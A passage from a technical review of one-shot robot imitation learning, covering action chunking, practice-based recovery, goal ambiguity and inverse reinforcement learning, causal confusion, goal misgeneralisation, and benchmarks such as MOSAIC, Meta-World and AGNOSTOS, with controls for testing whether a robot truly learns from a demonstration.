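Zeng and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, who trained on 50 or 100 recordings, found a large benefit from chunks on Tool Hang even with an expert that depended only on the current state. Zeng and colleagues add that the expert's own failures may have affected the data. Both studies used far more than one demonstration, so compounding errors could matter more in one-shot imitation, unless the training tasks have already taught the policy to recover, but neither study tested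 this.

However, the robot can't react while it executes a chunk. If a pill falls out of a bottle halfway through, the robot keeps pouring. Zeng and colleagues found that a longer history of frames can provide much of the same benefit as chunks. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames reached 93.2% while executing fewer than four actions at a time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. But a history can also lead a policy to neglect the demonstration. Chang and Gupta's one-shot policy inferred the goal from its recent frames instead.

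Chunks can even make errors worse if the system is unstable between observations. Robot arms usually avoid this because a fast low-level controller holds the gripper near its commanded position. The simulated running robot has no such controller, and chunks were disastrous there.

### Practice after the demonstration

A robot can also learn to recover from its own errors by practising the new task. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) uses a single demonstration as a memory that the robot consults throughout its practice.

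At each step, the system finds the demonstration frames that look most like the current camera image. It then compares the robot's last few frames with the demonstration up to the latest of those matches, allowing for differences in speed, and finds the segment that fits best. In the first phase of practice, the robot copies the action at the end of that segment. The system adds successful attempts to the demonstration as training data.

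In the second phase, the policy chooses the actions and learns by reinforcement learning. The more closely its recent frames match the demonstration, the higher its reward at each step. At first the policy must also stay close to the successful attempts, but this requirement weakens over time.

The researchers tested whether a real robot arm could reach a target, insert a plug into a cup and complete an opening task. The robot had one demonstration of each task and practised for less than an hour, including the time a person spent resetting the scene. Each figure below covers 60 trials.

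| Method | Target in the demonstrated place | Target moved |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstration | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Cloning the successful attempts | 96.7% | 68.3% |
| ReGIL | 96.7% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the successful attempts collected in the first phase. Reinforcement learning added 11.7 percentage points when the target moved, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.144). Cloning a single recording is also a weak baseline, and the researchers didn't compare ReGIL with a policy trained on other tasks.

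ReGIL avoids the need for expert labels, but the robot has to practise every new task separately and needs a signal of whether each attempt succeeded. The first phase also works only if copied actions succeed at least occasionally. In the plug task, four attempts failed because similar-looking views led the system to the wrong part of the demonstration.

### Obstacles absent from the demonstration

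Some unfamiliar states result from changes in the environment rather than the policy's errors. *Deep Demonstration Tracing* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert driving a route through a car park. When the learner tries to follow, a truck is blocking part of the route. Copying the expert's actions would cause a collision, so the learner has to leave the route, pass the truck and rejoin the route farther on.

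The DDT policy uses attention to compare the current state with every state in the demonstration. It retrieves the expert's actions from the most similar states and combines them with the current state to choose its own action. The policy can therefore use the demonstration to return to the expert's route even when none of the demonstrated actions suits the current state.

Neither this design nor cloning teaches the policy how to pass a truck, because the expert never had to pass one. Chen, Ye and colleagues therefore train DDT by reinforcement learning across many simulated tasks, each with its own demonstration. The reward combines similarity to the expert with success at the task. DDT's weights stay fixed on a new task, so it needs no practice after the demonstration.

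The researchers tested DDT on parking in mazes with new maps, demonstrations and obstacles, and on simulated arm tasks in which a block might slip from the gripper. When the block slipped, DDT went back for it, but an earlier one-shot imitator failed to pick it up again. The researchers report that DDT outperformed the existing one-shot methods on every task.

Like noise, the approach shifts the work of learning to recover to the training tasks, but it covers much larger disturbances. It also requires a simulator for every training task, with surprises similar to those the robot will meet later. A simulator can easily place a truck in a maze, but a tearing bag or spilling liquid is much harder to model.

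## What one demonstration leaves undetermined

One demonstration usually fits several goals, so a robot that performs every motion perfectly can still do the wrong task. Huang and colleagues point out that better motor skill can't resolve which goal was intended.

Suppose a table holds a red cup and a blue cup, and the red one is the leftmost object. A person picks up the red cup. The rule might be "the red cup", "any cup" or "the leftmost object", and all three are equally likely before the demonstration. Someone following the first or third rule was certain to pick up this cup, while someone following "any cup" would have chosen it half the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probabilities of the three rules after the demonstration are proportional to 1, ½ and 1. Dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

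A second demonstration with the same two cups changes these weights by an amount that depends on the layout:

| Rule | After one demonstration | After a second, red cup leftmost again | After a second, red cup not leftmost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red cup | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Any cup | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| The leftmost object | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0 |

Repeating the demonstration in the old layout never separates "red" from "leftmost". If the person picks up the red cup in a new layout where it isn't leftmost, that one demonstration rules out "leftmost". "Any cup" is still possible, but it doesn't need to be ruled out, because picking up the red cup satisfies both remaining rules.

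The first demonstration fits "red" and "leftmost" equally well, so a robot that has seen only that one has to choose between them using its prior, which comes from its training tasks. If colour identified the target object in nine times as many of those tasks as position did, the robot should favour "red" over "leftmost" by nine to one. If none of them used position, an ideal Bayesian learner would give "leftmost" a probability of zero, and no number of demonstrations could raise it.

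### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward function, which scores each action in each state, from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and noted that there are a great many. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing the reward that most clearly favours the observed policy over others, but this preference is itself an inductive bias.

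Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Its behaviour is more informative, because it shows how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. Even so, for any function *v* of the state, the reward

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

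produces exactly the policy π. Here λ sets how random the agent is, γ discounts future rewards, and the sum is the expected value of *v* in the next state. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state.

One demonstration leaves the reward undetermined because behaviour doesn't separate what an agent wants now from what it expects to gain later. A person who lifts a cup may want the cup, or may want to wipe the table under it. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. A second demonstration with the cup helps for the same reason if the layout is different.

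These results assume that the observer knows the whole policy, but one demonstration shows only a single path through a few states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour does not constrain the reward in states the demonstrator never reaches. One-shot imitation is still possible. A robot trained on ten landmarks, for example, has only ten goals to consider, and it needs the right action in the next scene rather than the exact reward.

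The theorems also assume that the demonstrator acts well. If someone meant to take the blue cup but grabbed the red one by mistake, the recording looks the same as if they had wanted the red one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that when an agent's rationality is unknown, its policy doesn't determine its reward, even if an observer sees it in many environments and prefers simple explanations. The observer needs further assumptions about what people want. When Skild AI's S1 corrected a demonstrator's clumsy handling of an egg, the assumption that the mess was unintended must have come from its training.

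### Causal confusion

A policy can also learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light. When it drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy with the same design, trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden, drives well.

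Past actions can mislead a policy in the same way. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 steps, a policy that only copies the previous action is correct 98% of the time but never starts to brake.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They gave some policies the previous action as an extra input, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies without this input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions of the expert's actions on withheld recordings but made the policy play worse.

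De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in which one policy saw the car's recent path and another did not. The policy that saw the path predicted held-out actions better, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy considers every subset of the inputs as a possible set of causes. Because *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, they train a single network with random inputs hidden, so that it can run on any subset. In one version, the system tries different subsets and uses the resulting rewards to learn which inputs to keep. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, a few dozen runs recovered most of the lost performance. The method works best when each input represents a separate feature of the scene. Because camera pixels don't do this, the researchers first trained a network to compress each game image into 30 or 50 numbers.

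Newer policies don't always copy their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well one action predicts the next. Policies that output a single predicted action depended on the previous action more than the experts did. In diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise as π0 does, this dependence was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Training diffusion policies with long histories to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones tripled their average success.

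Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), for example, study robots that learn from corrections. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, they add a small correction module to a large model whose weights stay fixed. If the model commands a movement of 2 and a person overrides it with 5, the module should learn to add 3. But if the module receives the model's command as an input, it can instead estimate the person's whole action and subtract 2. The large model's command then cancels out, and the small module has to predict the whole action by itself. Guo and colleagues prove that training the module this way is equivalent to ordinary cloning, whatever the amount of data. They solve the problem by withholding the model's command from the module.

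Their solution requires knowing which input is misleading. They note that nobody has shown that a fix for one kind of causal confusion works for another, and that some researchers attribute these failures to unfamiliar states instead.

The misleading feature can be hard to find. In a bookshelf task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot must pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the training data, each motion also tended to occur with a particular background colour. One diagnostic method wrongly attributed the robot's failures to the stacked book. Another identified the demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%.

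### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes a related failure in agents that learn from rewards. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin, and always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

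The training levels varied widely, but not in the coin's position. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In another experiment resembling the cup problem, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference came from the agent's inductive bias.

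A one-shot imitator that skilfully does the wrong task has failed in much the same way, as when the sweater-folding robot neatly folded the wrong sleeve. Langosco and colleagues also compare their result with the ambiguity of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning. But the CoinRun agent received the correct reward throughout training, and its goal was fixed in its weights by test time. An imitator gets its evidence about the goal at test time, so a better demonstration can still correct it. The comparison with CoinRun also works poorly for a robot that starts one fold and finishes another, because no single unintended goal explains what it did.

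### One attempt with feedback

A robot can resolve some of the ambiguity by trying the task and seeing whether it succeeds. *Watch, Try, Learn* (Zhou, Jang and colleagues, 2019) includes a simulated test with the cup ambiguity. Each scene has two kitchen objects, one on each side of a table. In some grasping tasks, the robot must grasp whichever object is on the demonstrated side, and in others it must grasp the demonstrated object wherever it is. The objects swap sides after the demonstration, so the two rules always require different objects. If both kinds of task are equally common, even a perfectly skilled robot working from the demonstration alone would grasp the wrong object half the time.

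The method uses two policies. The first receives the demonstration and makes one attempt, which is scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. The second receives the demonstration, the attempt and the score, then tries again. The first policy is trained and frozen before its attempts are recorded. The second trains on these recorded attempts, so it learns from the kinds of mistake the first one makes.

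When the policies received exact object positions, a policy without a demonstration succeeded in 9% of trials on new tasks. A demonstration raised this to 30%, and one attempt with feedback raised it to 42%. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed about 2,500 attempts per task to reach 39%.

Zhou and colleagues also watched videos of the policies that used camera images and counted the outcomes of both attempts:

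| First attempt | Then missed the right object | Then chose the wrong object or place | Then succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the right object | 23 | 12 | 15 |
| Chose the wrong object or place | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Succeeded | 6 | 3 | 20 |

Successes rose from 29 to 43 and misses fell from 50 to 34, but wrong choices rose from 24 to 26. The attempt therefore seems to have helped more with execution than with identifying the task. (Each set of counts adds up to 103, although the paper gives the total as 100 tasks.)

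One reason is that a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a wrong choice from a failed grasp. Suppose the robot has seen the first cup demonstration, the blue cup is now on the left, and the robot reaches for it and scores 0. If its grasps always work, the rule must be "the red cup". If it fumbles half its grasps, and the score is the only feedback, the weights become 0.57 for "the red cup", 0.14 for "any cup" and 0.29 for "the leftmost object". A robot that often fumbles therefore learns less from a score of 0, and may give up on the right object after missing it, as happened in 12 of the runs above.

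### Adding an instruction

The instruction "pick up the red cup" would resolve the ambiguity if the policy used it, but a policy may rely on the camera position instead. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of two instructions, each filmed from a different camera position. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot often did the first task. It succeeded in only 20% of trials that paired an instruction with the other instruction's camera position.

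They explain this by measuring how much the viewpoint reveals about the task. If two data sets share no tasks or viewpoints, and the two vary independently within each set, the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is

4/(*C* + 4),

where *C* is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the sets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each set, *C* is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 4 and the result falls to 0.5.

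Overlap between the sets weakens the link further. When Xing and colleagues added a third object, filmed from both camera positions, success on the unfamiliar pairings rose to 75%. But when each task had a different viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced another model's success to zero.

Changes to training can also make models rely more on instructions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) introduces "task scrubbing", an adversarial training method that discourages a VLA from using visual shortcuts. The method often eliminated these shortcuts in simulation and on real robots.

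These experiments gave the robot words without a demonstration. A policy given both may ignore the demonstration, as JEDI's simplest version may have done. To learn to use both, it probably needs some training examples in which the words leave out something the video shows, and others in which the video is ambiguous without the words.

### Reasoning about intent

*ICLR* (In-Context Imitation Learning with Visual Reasoning; Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends ICRT by adding a *visual trace* to each step of the demonstration. The trace is a line through five points in the camera image, showing the gripper's path from that moment to the end of the task. When the policy performs the task, it first predicts a trace for the new scene and then chooses actions based on that trace.

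The researchers trained the real robot on 825 demonstrations in scenes that always allowed several tasks. They then tested it on six new poking tasks and six new pick-and-place tasks. In the table, the robot earns half a point on the real pick-and-place tasks for picking up the right object but not placing it correctly.

| Method | Simulation | Real poking | Real pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
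| ICRT, without traces | 16.3% | 48.3% | 22.5% |
| Traces only in the robot's own run | 27.2% | 51.7% | 40.8% |
| Traces in the demonstration and the run | 33.3% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| The same training, but no traces predicted during the run | 54.1% | 65.0% | 46.7% |

Including traces in the demonstration clearly helped. In simulation, however, the model did best when it skipped the reasoning step at test time, so much of the benefit there came from training with traces. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the simulated data had too little variety for the model to predict traces reliably, and that errors in the predicted traces then caused errors in the actions.

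The predicted trace led to the wrong object or container in 8 of 20 failed runs on one real task and 9 of 20 on another. A person could see such a mistake in the trace and stop the robot before it acts.

A trace can't resolve the cup ambiguity, though, because it only contains information already in the recording. In the first cup demonstration, the line ends at the red cup under all three rules. Traces may help a model extract the goal when the demonstration specifies it, but otherwise the model still depends on its prior.

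### Asking for another example

Another demonstration can supply the missing information, but how much it supplies depends on the scene. After the first cup demonstration, the robot's uncertainty is 1.52 bits. Repeating the same layout would reduce this by 0.27 bits on average. A layout with the blue cup on the left would reduce it by 0.80 bits, about three times as much, whichever cup the person picked up. The robot should therefore ask for a demonstration in a scene where its leading explanations predict different actions.

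De Haan and colleagues used this principle in a second version of their method, which finds the states where policies based on different inputs disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, it recovered part of the lost performance with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the first task and tens of thousands for the second. The questions didn't help on the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the score.

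Extra demonstrations that aren't chosen this way may add little. Nguyen and colleagues tested their full method on putting a tomato in a grey bowl. It scored between 55% and 65% with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three. With ten runs each, these scores show no clear improvement. The demonstrations differed mainly in the distracting objects around the tomato. Extra demonstrations helped much more in Vosylius and Johns's experiment, where each one used a different object.

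A robot also doesn't need to ask every time its goal is uncertain. If the red cup is leftmost again, all three rules lead to the same action. If the blue cup is leftmost, an ideal policy trained by cloning would give each cup a probability of one half, and the robot could treat that split as a signal to ask before moving.

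## Tests on unseen tasks: new combinations and new skills

A demonstration can show a robot which cup to pick up, but it helps little if the robot has never learned to pick anything up. Most one-shot tests use tasks whose motions the robot has already practised. To test new skills, researchers withhold whole kinds of task from training, and robots usually succeed far less often on those tasks.

### Withholding one task in seven

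Early one-shot imitators trained on many variations of a single task, such as stacking blocks in different orders, and were tested on similar ones. Mandi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning*, criticised this practice and built a wider test with seven simulated tasks. The robot has to open a door, open or close a drawer, press a button, stack blocks, throw a ball through a hoop, fit a nut onto a peg, or put an object in a bin. Using a different block, button or bin counts only as a variation of a task, and there are 61 variations in all. For each variation, the researchers recorded 100 demonstration videos of one model of robot arm and 100 runs of the different model that has to imitate it.

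The MOSAIC policy builds on the transformer of Dasari and Gupta. An extra loss trains it to produce similar features for frames close together in a video and different features for other frames.

The researchers trained one version of MOSAIC on all seven tasks. They also trained versions on only six of the seven, then gave each one a demonstration of the task left out of its training.

| Task | Included in training | Withheld | Withheld, then fine-tuned |
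|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 68.3% | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Drawer | 55.8% | 15.0% | 52.5% |
| Button | 69.4% | 5.0% | 51.1% |
| Block stacking | 70.6% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Basketball | 49.7% | 0% | 72.8% |
| Nut and peg | 30.7% | 0% | 73.3% |

The average success rate was 57% when training included the task and 4% when it didn't. Some of that 4% may be luck, because an untrained network succeeded at the door task in 2.5% of runs by accidentally hitting the door.

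The "included" column covers new layouts of variations the policy had trained on. These experiments don't cover the intermediate case, a new variation of a trained task. Chang and Gupta tested the older transformer on two such variations, untrained pairings of a familiar object and a familiar bin, and its success fell to 10%.

Fine-tuning worked well, but it was far from one-shot learning because it used 100 robot recordings of every variation, a total of 400 for the door and 1,200 for basketball. The fine-tuned policy beat one trained from scratch on the same recordings on block stacking (98.3% to 79.3%), basketball and the nut task, but did worse on the drawer and the button. Training on the other tasks had evidently taught the network something useful for stacking, and Mandi and colleagues suggest this was mainly how to extract visual features. However, a single demonstration wasn't enough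 for the network to learn to stack blocks.

The zeros in the table may reflect the small training set, only six tasks, more than a limit of one-shot imitation. Patel and colleagues' drawing robot kept improving on new drawings until it had trained on about 1,000. But adding tasks lowered success on the bin task, from 88.5% for a policy trained on it alone to 42.1% for the policy trained on all seven.

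### Meta-World and its revision

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, created 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a window or inserting a peg. The learner gets no demonstration and has to adapt by trial and error, using rewards. The benchmark still tests whether experience with some tasks helps with others, at three levels:

- ML1 uses one task. The learner trains with 50 arrangements of the object and goal, and the test uses 50 others.
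- ML10 has ten training tasks and five different test tasks.
- ML45 has 45 training tasks and five different test tasks.

The learner never receives the name of the task or the position of the goal. The researchers chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks, because a robot that has never encountered a door is unlikely to learn quickly how to open one.

They tested MAML, RL² and PEARL, a method that summarises the robot's experience of a task in a vector.

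| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, test tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 14.5% | 22% |

These figures come from a 2021 update of the paper. They average the highest success rates reached, so they are somewhat flattering.

RL² lost 51 percentage points between the training and test tasks of ML10. MAML lost less than one point on ML45, but only because it had learned the training tasks so poorly, and PEARL did better on the test tasks than on the training tasks. A small gap therefore does not by itself show good generalisation. With only five test tasks, the average also depends heavily on how easy those five are.

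The benchmark's developers replaced its reward functions without documenting the change. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward reached about 1,200 on success, while the new one has a maximum of 10. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that later papers had compared scores from the two versions as if they were equivalent. For example, one comparison of multi-task methods listed a score of 85.4% on ten tasks for a method called PaCo. When McLean and colleagues ran PaCo themselves, it scored 73.6% with the new rewards and 26.2% with the old ones.

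Their revision offers both sets of rewards under explicit names, adds an intermediate benchmark with 25 training tasks, and lets researchers assemble their own task sets. In their tests, the choice of rewards didn't significantly affect MAML, but RL² did much worse with the old rewards, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input.

MAML also performed about the same whatever the size of the task set, whereas more tasks clearly helped in the drawing experiment. Forty-five tasks may be too few, or MAML may be unable to use the variety. McLean and colleagues point out that current methods do better on ML1 than on ML10 and ML45, and they recommend benchmarks with test tasks that change more than an object's position but are not entirely different from the training tasks.

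### AGNOSTOS: 23 tasks without a demonstration

Large robot models are trained on far more data than MAML models were, so they might handle unfamiliar tasks better. The AGNOSTOS benchmark, presented at NeurIPS 2025, tests this. In *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on 18 RLBench tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and tested them on 23 others. Thirteen of these (Level 1) share some objects or motions with the training tasks, and the other ten (Level 2) share neither. The models receive an instruction in words but no demonstration of the new task.

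The researchers also proposed their own method, X-ICM, which gives an ordinary language model 18 demonstrations written out as text, much as Di Palo and Johns did. All of these come from the training tasks. A network trained to predict how a scene will look at the end of a task selects the demonstrations that most resemble the new task. *Zero-WAM* (2026) mistakenly describes X-ICM as using a recording of the unseen task.

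| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | All 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on RLBench alone | 19.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16.9% | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| π0 | 21.7% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| X-ICM, 7 billion parameters | 28.6% | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| X-ICM, 72 billion parameters | 37.6% | 20.3% | 30.1% |

Broad pretraining gave OpenVLA no advantage over a model trained on RLBench alone, and it gave π0 an advantage of only a few points. Every earlier model failed completely on at least eight of the 23 tasks.

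The examples in the prompt helped X-ICM. The larger model's success rate rose quickly as the number of examples grew from 1 to 12, then levelled off. It was 25.2% with randomly chosen examples, and choosing similar ones added about five points. X-ICM's lead over π0 is harder to interpret, because the simulator gave X-ICM the exact position of every object, while π0 worked from images.

The Level 2 averages also depend heavily on one task, "USB". π0 succeeded at it in 97.3% of attempts but averaged only 2.5% on the other nine tasks. Without USB, the larger X-ICM's average drops from 20.3% to 11.6%. One of the models trained only on the 18 RLBench tasks also reached 89.3% on USB. The task's object and action may have new names, but these models can evidently already make the arm movement it needs. Sorting tasks by the names of their objects and actions is therefore an imperfect measure of how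 new they are to a robot.

In *Decompose and Recompose*, Zhang, Wu and Han (2026) report a newer score of 26.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model. They label each step of the training demonstrations with a skill, such as reaching or grasping, and ask a language model to plan the new task as a sequence of these skills. They then choose examples for the prompt that together cover as much of the plan as possible. With randomly chosen, unlabeled examples, the score was 21.6%. The method scored higher than X-ICM at the same model size but lower than the larger X-ICM. On five real tasks, it averaged 36%.

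In these tests the robot never sees the new task performed, so they aren't one-shot imitation, but they give a rough idea of how well it can do from earlier training alone. IMOP received one demonstration of each new task and succeeded 41.3% of the time, but on a different selection of RLBench tasks, so the difference in success rates doesn't show how much a demonstration helps.

### Controls for a claim of one-shot learning

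A robot can score well on a new task without having learned from the demonstration. Swapping the demonstration in a scene that allows several tasks, as in the JEDI test, would reveal this. Suppose a robot opens a pouch in 60% of runs after someone shows it how, and in 55% of runs after a demonstration of turning the pouch over. The choice of demonstration then accounts for only five percentage points.

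Huang and colleagues recommend a complementary test that changes only what shouldn't matter, such as the person demonstrating, to check that the robot's choice stays the same. They also describe LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives models a new but feasible instruction in a familiar layout. The models often still performed the task associated with that layout.

Testing the robot without the demonstration measures how much it can do from the scene and its training alone. This test can overstate the demonstration's value if the policy has never run without one, because an empty input may disrupt it. Another useful comparison is the best available system that doesn't use demonstrations. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that AMP1, which works from written instructions, solved every episode of a benchmark with 120 manipulation tasks at the first attempt. A perfect score by a one-shot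 learner on those tasks would therefore not show that it had learned from the demonstrations. Other benchmarks leave much more room for improvement. In *RobotWorld* (2026), the best of five models completed 16 of 84 varied robot tasks.

Comparing a demonstration with an instruction or a goal image tests whether the demonstration adds anything to a simpler description of the task. The comparison is fair only if the instruction or image contains the same information as the demonstration. If a video shows the order of eight steps and the instruction says only "make coffee", a policy given the video may do better just because it was shown the order. Huang and colleagues suggest writing out the order in the instruction. In Skild AI's comparison on unseen tasks, S1 scored 66% and a policy that follows instructions scored 9%, but the gap may partly reflect a difference in the information each was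 given. Skild AI says that language is often too coarse to specify a new sequence, and that there may be no concise instruction for it. Testing the instruction-following policy with long, step-by-step instructions would show how much of the gap remains.

Searching the training data for similar examples tests whether a task is new. After being fine-tuned on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, GEN-1.5 used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. Generalist AI then searched descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes for similar behaviour, and the closest matches were not very similar. But a search of descriptions can miss a similar motion with a different name, such as scooping flour, so it would help to compare recorded movements as well. When a developer doesn't disclose its training data, an outsider can still test whether the robot depends on the demonstration, but not whether the task is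 new.

Success rates for individual steps can also hide how rarely the robot finishes the whole task. Zhou and colleagues had X-ICM clear a real table in three steps. In 20 runs, it stacked the cups 8 times, then put them on a plate 5 times, and placed a mango on top once. Of the runs that reached each step, 40%, 62.5% and 20% succeeded. These rates average 41%, but the robot cleared the table in only 5% of runs. Partial scores have the same problem in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers 100 tasks such as cooking hot dogs and laying floor tiles. The robot never completed twelve of the tasks, but it received partial credit on ten of them.

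The table shows how these controls apply to GEN-1.5 and S1, with examples from other 2026 systems. "No score" means the company's announcement gives no success rate for that comparison.

| Control | GEN-1.5 | S1 | Examples elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another demonstration, same scene | Two prompts for one pouch, no score | No score | JEDI; BPP folding a sweater |
| No demonstration | No score | No score | GPT-6 Astra |
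| Instruction or goal image | No score | Instruction, same training data | BPP, with both; HOST, with an instruction |
| Search of the training data | For a fine-tuned task | For flipping | BPP, whose training drawings came from a program |
| Success on whole tasks | Yes, on short tasks | Steps only | RoboTTT building circuits |

The most surprising omission is the scores without a demonstration, because that test needs no new training and little extra work. S1's comparison with instructions is strong evidence that its demonstrations matter, but it doesn't show whether they supply a plan or a movement.

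### Selecting an old skill or teaching a new one

A demonstration might help by showing the robot which of its existing skills to use and in what order. The robot might also learn from it a movement it could not make before.

Most of the evidence fits the more modest account. MOSAIC could stack blocks from one demonstration only if it had trained on stacking. The new circuits in RoboTTT's tests were built from a familiar kit, and the new action sequences in LIBERO-Gen consisted of trained actions. Some of S1's behaviour also fits this account. In one clip, the demonstrator waters a plant with a watering can, but the robot has only a cup of water and uses that instead. The demonstration doesn't show how to pour from a cup, so the robot must have already had that skill.

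The best evidence for new skills comes from HOST and S1. HOST succeeded 62% of the time on tasks that its developers say require skills absent from training. Skild AI says that S1 can recombine skills and learn new ones, such as flipping a pancake, digging a hole in soil for a plant, and pressing a coffee filter into a funnel. But the company gives no separate success rate for these new movements. The 66% is an average over all the steps in the unseen tasks, and many of those steps are probably ordinary grasps and placements. If a third of the steps required new movements, a robot could score almost 67% while failing all of that third. The videos show S1 making new movements successfully, but not how often it does so.

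The answer also depends on what counts as a skill. MT3 replays the recorded path, so when it irons shorts, the movement comes from the demonstration. But a fuller skill includes knowing how to respond when something goes wrong. A demonstration of a successful pancake flip doesn't show what to do if the pancake slides off the spatula, so a robot that handles this must have learned to do so elsewhere or worked it out from related experience. S1 often tries again after a mistake, even on unseen tasks such as assembling a skateboard wheel. The demonstration may therefore supply a new path while earlier training supplies the corrections, in which case both accounts are partly right.

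Retraining the model would be the most direct way to tell whether a demonstration teaches a new skill or prompts the model to use one it learned in training. A developer could remove every recording in which a robot or person slides a flat tool under an object, retrain the model, and give it the pancake demonstration again. To control for the smaller dataset, the developer would train a second model with the same amount of unrelated data removed. If only the first model failed, the original success depended on a movement learned in training. If both models still flipped the pancake, that would be good evidence that the demonstration can teach the movement. This test would be very expensive with 100,000 hours of data, but researchers could run it with a smaller model or in simulation.

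Other tests take less work. A researcher could describe the familiar steps in words and see whether the robot does equally well without the video. If so, it already had the necessary movements. A researcher could also measure how far each test movement is from the nearest one in the training data, and plot success against that distance, with and without a demonstration. The benefit of a demonstration should disappear as the distance grows if demonstrations only select skills, but some benefit should remain even for tasks with no close match if they teach movements.

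A task can also be new because of its rule, even if it requires no new movement. Huang and colleagues propose a test in which the robot can already handle every object and make every placement. In the easiest version, it chooses between two familiar routines, such as putting things in the left or right bin. In a harder version, it combines familiar rules about colour and order. In the hardest, it must use examples to infer a kind of rule that was absent from its training, such as which slot each size of object belongs in. As with the cups, one example may not be enough to identify such a rule. They also cite language experiments in which examples helped even when their labels were wrong, apparently because they showed the model what kind of task it faced. A demonstration could help a robot in the same way without teaching it the rule.
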